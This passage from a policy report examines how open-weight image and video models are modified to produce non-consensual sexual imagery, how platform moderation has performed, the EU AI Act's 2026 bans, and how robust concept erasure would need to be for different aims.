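The study also compares three generations of Stable Diffusion on a large platform for sharing modified models. The search counts cover three words for explicit content, and the last column gives the ratio of explicit modified models to others.

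| Family | Explicit pictures filtered from training data | Explicit search results | Explicit modified models | Ratio to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | No | Over 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Yes | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Not reported | Over 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The drop in explicit models for version 2 is weaker evidence for filtering than it looks, because other modified models also became much rarer. Judging from the ratios, version 2 had only about 900 modified models of other kinds, compared with about 76,000 for version 1. Explicit models were about 200 times rarer on version 2 and other models were about 80 times rarer, so explicit models fell by a factor of only about two and a half relative to other models.

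Filtering may have caused some of version 2's general unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote users who complained that the model handled nudity, celebrities and artists' styles badly, and one who said people had abandoned it for that reason. But a new text encoder or disappointing picture quality could also have driven users away. Popularity, quality and safeguards changed together, so the counts can't show the effect of each.

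Kamachee and colleagues selected ten families of open-weight video models, each with a general-purpose model downloaded more than 10,000 times in a month, then searched online forums for each family's name and counted the results. Two families, Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86 percent of the results in forums devoted to sexual content and 40 percent in general forums. Cosmos, whose developer reported testing for sexual content, accounted for less than 0.1 percent in the sexual forums and 6 percent in the general ones.

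Safeguards don't explain this pattern well. Wan ranked high even though Alibaba reported filtering, while Mochi 1, whose developer reported no safeguards, had a share of only 0.2 percent in the sexual forums. People who make explicit videos may prefer the models that produce the best videos or run on the cheapest hardware.

Search results also count mentions and files, not people or victims, and Kamachee and colleagues use all explicit content as a proxy for content made without consent. More importantly, none of the ten developers' technical reports mentions erasing concepts or training a model to resist tampering. Judging by those reports, the comparison includes no erased model, so it can't show whether erasure reduces abuse. It supports the broader claim that a few models and the communities around them account for much of the activity.

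### Where modified copies circulate

Once a restored copy exists, how easily people can get it depends on the platforms that store models, list them in search results and publish instructions. If a platform removes the copy, every later user has to look harder for it, and users can't divide that extra work among themselves.

One of these platforms publicly reported that its users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters on its site in 2024. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched two platforms for words that often appear in the names of models made for abusive pictures, and found more than 29,000 models. These models are worth inspecting, but the figure isn't a count of abusive models because a name doesn't prove what a model is for.

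The best evidence on moderation comes from May 2025, when one of the platforms banned models that imitate real people after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. The news outlet 404 Media called the ban a major blow to the makers of non-consensual pornography. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to another platform. That platform also prohibited non-consensual sexual content, but it left some of the models available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

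So the ban disrupted the supply without ending it, and nobody has measured how many people stopped looking. Its effect would probably have lasted longer if the second platform had enforced its own rules promptly. Moderation also achieves little if a platform deletes every restored copy of an erased model but still offers the original. The platform has good reasons to offer a popular general-purpose model that most people use lawfully.

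Many abusers don't need a model platform. In October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. For 22 members, they found pages that combined a biography or portrait with a link to a tool for generating such pictures. They write that much of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. They recommend giving duties to app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars, and requiring search engines to remove all results for a site once authorities have seized it.

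### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and its wording doesn't require an identifiable person.

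The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full test for providers (broadly, those who put a system on the market or into service). A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to generate such material. A provider also breaks it if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct observed or reported misuse.

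The law therefore requires the provider of a general image generator that could foreseeably produce this material to take preventive measures, but it doesn't prescribe which ones. Recital 12, in the regulation's preamble, suggests measures such as data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Concept erasure isn't on the list, but the list is open, and an edit that stops a model from drawing nudity could serve the same purpose. According to the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable workarounds that don't involve significant technical modification.

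*AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), from the law firm William Fry, stresses that a system's capability alone does not trigger the ban, but suggests that a provider who relied only on contractual terms would struggle to show adequate safeguards. On that reading, a licence that forbids abuse would not be enough for an open-weight release. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, advises providers to prioritise filtering training data and using classifiers on inputs and outputs. Of these measures, only filtering has an effect that stays in the weights after a download.

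For downloadable models, much depends on what counts as a significant technical modification, which neither the new article nor the recital defines. Switching off a safety checker is so easy that it would be hard to call significant, so a model with no other safeguard seems unlikely to satisfy the law. Retraining the denoiser is more likely to count, since it changes the weights. If it does, an erasure could satisfy the law by withstanding prompts and simple changes of settings, even if a few minutes of training would undo it. Installing an adapter that someone else has trained falls between these cases, because it changes how the model behaves but requires little skill.

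The ban applies to AI systems, and it is also uncertain when a file of weights alone falls under it. The AI Act deals with general-purpose models separately, in Chapter V. According to a summary by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, further training can transfer a provider's obligations to whoever modifies the model under the guidelines on that chapter. Those guidelines don't determine who counts as the provider under the new ban. The recital mentions open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers had downloadable systems in mind, but it does so when discussing corrections after misuse, which must be reasonable given how the provider released the system. A provider might be able to publish a safer version, but couldn't alter the copies that people already have. Shultz and colleagues had asked in October for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests that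 they didn't regard this as settled.

Someone who restores a model specifically to make such pictures and then offers it as a working system would fall much more clearly under the ban, because abuse is the system's intended purpose. Deployers, who use a system without having supplied it, break the ban only if they use it to generate the prohibited material deliberately, not if they do so by accident. The AI Act exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations when they act for purely personal purposes, so criminal law may matter more for them.

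The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines for the bans until 8 January 2027, so its interpretation may still change. On the first day of the bans, it also asked two app stores, Google Search and Meta about the availability of apps that undress people in photographs.

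Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to a Politico report cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act.

### How strong an erasure needs to be

A developer who wants to spare users from accidental nudity only needs to suppress it. The suppression should work on indirect prompts as well as explicit ones, and ideally survive ordinary fine-tuning. Damage to other pictures matters a lot, because a school or design studio may make thousands of harmless pictures for each one that the erasure improves. A separate adapter or filter can be enough, since these users have no reason to remove it.

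Honouring an artist's request may take more, depending on what the artist wants. If a painter objects to people typing their name and getting imitations, suppression mostly resolves the complaint, if it also works for paraphrases and leaves other painters' styles alone. If the painter wants the model to retain nothing learned from their work, only removal would be enough, and existing tests can't establish removal in a large model. A person who asks a developer to erase their face has the same problem, and someone could also discover their name by comparing the edited and original weights.

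Preventing deliberate abuse is the most demanding aim. The erasure has to withstand retraining, the original model has to stay private, and restored copies and equally capable models have to be hard to obtain. The developer also has to choose what to erase, and can't erase only non-consensual sexual images. A denoiser has no information about consent, and Kamachee and colleagues note that the capabilities needed for consensual sexual images are the same as, or very similar to, those needed for abusive ones. Erasing nudity also removes medical illustration, life drawing and lawful adult work. Erasing the names of famous people doesn't protect a private person whose photographs the abuser already has.
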